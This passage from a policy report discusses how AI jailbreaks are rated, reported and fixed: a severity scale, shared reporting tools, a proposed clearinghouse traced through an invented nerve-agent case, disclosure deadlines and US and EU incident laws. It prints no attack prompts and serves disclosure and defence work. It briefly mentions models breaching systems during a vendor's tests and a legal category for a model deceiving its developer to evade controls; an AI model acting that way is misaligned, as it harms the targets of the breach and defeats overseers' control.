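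The jailbreak was usable for much less than 18 days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and withdrew it on 12 June, so Amazon's technique worked on the public model for about three days at most. Nobody could use it on Fable 5 after the withdrawal. When a company repairs a model that stays online, customers notice little, but the jailbreak keeps working during the repair.

Political pressure can therefore end an exposure almost at once, though with great harm to honest users. This does not show how fast a developer can repair a jailbreak, and the pressure may even slow the repair. With the model offline, Anthropic could not release a quick partial fix and improve it the following week, as it might have otherwise, because it needed a version that would satisfy the government the first time.

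### A scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version after Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, adds up scores for four properties:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for help that would be valuable even to an expert.
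- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that helps with only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little skill and effort someone who already has the jailbreak needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

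The total places a jailbreak on one of five levels. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The examples in the table are illustrations based on the four properties, not official definitions.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational | The model finds a flaw that free scanners already find |
| CJS-1 | Low | The model gives slightly better help than other tools on one kind of task, after many skilled attempts |
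| CJS-2 | Medium | The model gives clearly better help on a few kinds of attack, but the jailbreak is hard to find |
| CJS-3 | High | The model gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack to people who know the jailbreak |
| CJS-4 | Critical | The same help is available to anyone who copies a public jailbreak, and it works on the first try |

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is automatically rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software used worldwide, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

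For other jailbreaks, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise. They might do so if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak, or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, several weaker models could do everything that Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. If so, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would be rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. But the rating depends on running that comparison first, and officials had no such results on the afternoon of 12 June. A scale like this can prevent a similar crisis only if the government is willing to wait for the tests, or if CAISI can run them within hours.

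The scoring may also delay fixes for privately reported jailbreaks. Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak, and one reports it confidentially while the other posts it on X. The public report scores higher on discoverability, which fairly reflects the immediate danger. But a developer that handles the highest-scoring reports first would leave the confidential one until later, even though a fix would do the most good before anyone else finds the technique.

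For the most severe jailbreaks on the scale, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It sets no number of days for fixing jailbreaks at any other level. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has since released a similar system. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores much the same four properties from zero to three and combines them into a rating from low to critical. The Forum says a jailbreak that scores zero may still need attention through a company's normal procedures. It set 21 December as the deadline for comments on this first version and advised against relying on the system in the meantime. Both systems cover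 only cyber jailbreaks, so neither would help a developer rate a jailbreak report about nerve agents.

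## Proposals for shared reporting and deadlines

A severity scale helps a developer decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but only after someone reports them to that developer. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed common ways to report jailbreaks to every affected company, along with limits on how long a jailbreak can stay secret. Early versions of some parts of these plans exist, but nobody has shown that they make developers fix jailbreaks sooner.

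### One report for every affected developer

In March 2025, 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report nothing, while others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Longpre also said in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people keep flaws secret because they fear losing their accounts or being prosecuted.

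The group designed a standard report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the company policies it violates. The report should also state how often the harmful output appears, which is particularly useful for jailbreaks because they often work only some of the time. If a jailbreak works on 12 of 50 attempts, an engineer who tries it three times will see only refusals about 44% of the time. Without the success rate, she might close the report as impossible to reproduce.

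The proposal also calls for every developer to offer a safe harbour, under which it wouldn't take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken its testing rules. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the protection should extend to account bans. This would be harder to arrange than a promise not to sue, because the software that monitors accounts can't distinguish someone testing jailbreaks from an attacker. Developers would probably have to register testers in advance or restore their accounts afterwards.

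A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to all affected companies, including those that build products on someone else's model. For sensitive flaws, it would set a publication date and consider requests for more time.

This plan would help when jailbreak reports reach the wrong place or only one of several affected companies, and when researchers stay silent out of fear. It would help less when a company decides not to act on a clear report, because the center could publish the flaw but couldn't order a fix.

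### FLARE-AI

Some of the same researchers have since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first compares 12 existing reporting systems. A form from the research organisation MITRE had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the name of the model but had no standard field for its version or how the person had reached it, both of which can affect the safeguards. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, which greatly affects how urgent it is.

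FLARE-AI is a free online form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be illegal. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and 30 fields, depending on how much detail she wants to give. The software turns her answers into a standard file and suggests developers, databases and government agencies that should receive it. She can send it to them or just download it.

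*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, on 1 July. It was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that without it, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Saving that time would do little to speed up a fix that takes months, but it could encourage reports from researchers who would otherwise be put off by the tedium. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had previously found, which helped the team remove confusing questions. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster handling.

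CERT/CC is one of the organisations connected to FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports enter VINCE, the platform CERT/CC already uses for software flaws. Experts review each report and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. CERT/CC had already coordinated disclosure of cross-model jailbreaks in 2025, so the main benefit is that AI researchers who have never heard of CERT/CC may now reach it.

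However, FLARE-AI doesn't change the rules of the companies that receive its reports. Google's disclosure programme still excludes jailbreaks of Gemini, even when they are clearly described.

### Sharing between competitors

Developers can also warn each other about jailbreaks. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among its examples of such information. In February 2026, its *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and that the exchanges had helped them improve their safeguards.

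This is evidence that companies use the agreement, but the Forum doesn't say how many jailbreaks they shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or how long fixes took. Longpre and colleagues wrote a few months later that there was little evidence of developers sharing reports with competitors. Both accounts could be right, since outsiders would see little sign of confidential exchanges.

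If a bounty's secrecy terms stop a researcher from sharing a jailbreak, the company can still pass it on under the agreement. But the company would have to choose to help a competitor, and the agreement covers only the Forum's members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately over about seven weeks, with Google last. The case didn't involve a jailbreak, and a late announcement doesn't necessarily mean a late fix. Still, it suggests that companies given the same warning need to agree on a date if they are to publish together.

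### A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to start with narrower secrecy agreements. These would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also warn governments and other affected developers. This change would take companies little effort and would directly address the risk that one company fixes a jailbreak while another never hears of it.

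Another proposal is for developers to publish severity rubrics that an outside biologist or security specialist could apply. Ideally, a researcher could appeal a severity rating to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. This would make it harder for companies to rate reports too low, although a company could still take months to fix a jailbreak it agreed was severe. Year-round reporting channels, covering both hacking and CBRN weapons, would help researchers who find a jailbreak when no suitable bounty is open.

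Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse as a longer-term measure. It would take in reports, have specialists grade them, and notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. It would also store shared examples for training classifiers, pay researchers with funds from developers, and publish how long each model's developer took to fix reported jailbreaks.

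Those repair times would be useful because public accounts over-represent jailbreaks that stayed open. But the clearinghouse would have to include the jailbreaks that developers hadn't fixed. Suppose a developer receives ten reports and fixes six of them, after 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 days, while four remain open after 200 days. The median for the fixed jailbreaks is 12 days, but the median for all ten is 25. A company could lower the median for fixed jailbreaks by ignoring every difficult report. It could lower both medians by blocking only the reported wording, unless the clearinghouse tests rewordings before it counts a jailbreak as fixed.

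Developers would fund the rewards and help write the rubric, which would give them some influence over the organisation judging them. This is still better than letting each company grade its own failures, as long as no company can withdraw its funding over a bad grade.

The US government has already set up an AI clearinghouse for software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House's June 2026 executive order, called for a voluntary body to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair, but it doesn't mention jailbreaks. The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. If someone used a jailbroken chatbot to find a flaw in a bank's software, Gold Eagle could help the bank fix the flaw, but the jailbreak would keep working.

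### Following one jailbreak through the clearinghouse

The table follows an invented jailbreak that gets chatbots from companies A, B, C and D to explain how to make a nerve agent.

| Day | What happens | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher sends the clearinghouse one report | She fears a lawsuit and doesn't send it |
| 3 | Staff confirm that the jailbreak works | Hundreds of trivial reports are ahead of hers |
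| 8 | A chemist grades the answers | Few qualified chemists are available |
| 10 | Staff notify all four companies, and a 60-day embargo begins | D doesn't accept jailbreak reports |
| 20 | A fixes its classifier and shares the training examples | A doesn't want to help its competitors |
| 30 | Staff try rewordings, which fail on A and B but work on C | C insists that it has fixed the jailbreak |
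| 50 | C's second fix passes the same test | The new classifier blocks too many chemistry students |
| 70 | The embargo ends, and the jailbreak still works on D | D asks for more time |

The exposure window, counted from the report, is 20 days for A, at most 30 for B, at most 50 for C and more than 70 for D. The clearinghouse probably helped B, which could use A's training examples, and C, which might otherwise have blocked only the exact prompt. But A learned of the jailbreak ten days later than it would have if the researcher had emailed the company directly and somebody had read the email. The clearinghouse could avoid most of this delay by notifying companies as soon as its staff had reproduced the jailbreak, and grading it afterwards.

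Low-severity reports could delay urgent ones. If 60 reports arrive each week and staff can check 40, the backlog after ten weeks is 200 reports, or five weeks' work. A report about nerve agents would then wait five weeks if staff handled reports in order of arrival. Software security already has this problem. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which assigns standard identification numbers to software flaws, said growing numbers of reports were adding to the work of checking reports and repairing flaws. They also stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk. A clearinghouse would need to sort reports by possible harm as they arrived, before checking them thoroughly.

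Reformers disagree about whether people who report jailbreaks should have to identify themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to verify the identity of everyone who submits a jailbreak, which would discourage spam and make it easier to enforce an embargo. Longpre and Appel want researchers to be able to report anonymously to developers, because some fear retaliation. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports but require identification before paying a reward or giving anyone access to other people's jailbreaks.

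A collection of working jailbreaks would also attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which FLARE-AI largely avoids by not storing reports centrally. A clearinghouse that retests fixes and hosts training examples would have to store the prompts. It could keep them on isolated computers and limit the number of staff who can read them, but they could still leak from any company it notifies.

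Faster fixes would leave fewer working jailbreaks for a thief to steal. If the clearinghouse received 50 serious jailbreaks a year and developers took an average of 60 days to fix each one, about eight would be working at any time. Cutting the average to 20 days would reduce that to about three. Developers already store the jailbreaks people report to them, so the added risk comes mainly from keeping several companies' jailbreaks in one place. That risk seems worth taking for cross-model jailbreaks, which would otherwise keep working on the models of companies that nobody had warned. It is harder to justify for a jailbreak that works on only one company's model if that company has a reliable reporting channel.

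### Arguments for and against a fixed deadline

In the invented case, D still hasn't fixed the jailbreak when the embargo ends. The clearinghouse must then decide whether to publish.

Project Zero's experience with software suggests that a fixed deadline gives companies a reason to hurry. Someone else may also find the jailbreak before the developer fixes it. If the chance of that were 1% a day, the cumulative chance would be 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. And if the researcher has no right to publish, the developer can keep asking for more time with little consequence.

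The main argument against a fixed deadline is that D may not have a technique fix by then. If the clearinghouse published the method, anyone could use it to get help making a nerve agent, and D might have to choose between withdrawing its model and leaving it exposed. If the model were open-weight, even withdrawing it wouldn't help.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, generally publishes serious vulnerabilities within 60 days of telling the developer, according to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026). These include universal jailbreaks that would give attackers meaningful help and for which a specific fix is feasible. Transluce allows more time only by mutual agreement, when the developer is making a good-faith effort. It can withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially when nobody can fix the flaw, as with open-weight models.

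Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer to check whether a repair works on wordings the engineers haven't seen. This is a good defence against fixes that block only the reported prompts. A more doubtful exception lets Transluce give no advance notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. That puts pressure on the company, but the public bears much of the risk if the jailbreak is dangerous. The policy dates only from August 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works.

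The best compromise is probably to publish the basic facts on a fixed date and the method on a flexible one. On day 70, the clearinghouse could announce that the jailbreak exists, how serious it is, when each company heard about it and which ones have fixed it. The method could stay secret for as long as it remained dangerous. Attackers would learn that D's model was worth attacking, but this would add fairly little to what they know, because government testers already report finding jailbreaks in every system they test. The threat of publication would be weaker than in software security, where companies know that attackers will get the details too. For jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction, keeping the method private is worth weakening the threat.

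Sixty days should be enough for most classifier updates, judging by experiments in which retraining took hours or days. Redesigning a set of safeguards can take many months. A developer that needs that long could get an extension if it first releases a partial fix, such as a stricter filter for the most dangerous subjects.

### What the law requires

A clearinghouse could publish how long a company takes to fix a jailbreak, but only a law could compel the company to act. The laws of the European Union, California and New York require developers to report some serious incidents, but not to accept jailbreak reports from outsiders or to fix a reported jailbreak by a certain date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes a similar distinction, treating jailbreaks as information to share with others in the field and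 incident reports as notices that companies send to authorities after an event.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to fix jailbreaks. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer that knowingly left a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons unfixed might breach the duty to reduce risks, even if nobody had used the jailbreak. But the Act sets no deadline for fixes, so regulators would have to argue that case on its facts.

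According to the California Legislature's summary, the state's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual death, injury or catastrophe, so a working jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm wouldn't normally qualify. The law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within 30 days, the state might be able to enforce that deadline.

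New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also describes a kind of incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't fit that description, because the user is deceiving the model.

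IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents to New York. A researcher could use this route if attackers had already caused such an incident with a jailbreak, but if she had only shown that the jailbreak worked, she would still depend on the developer to read her email.
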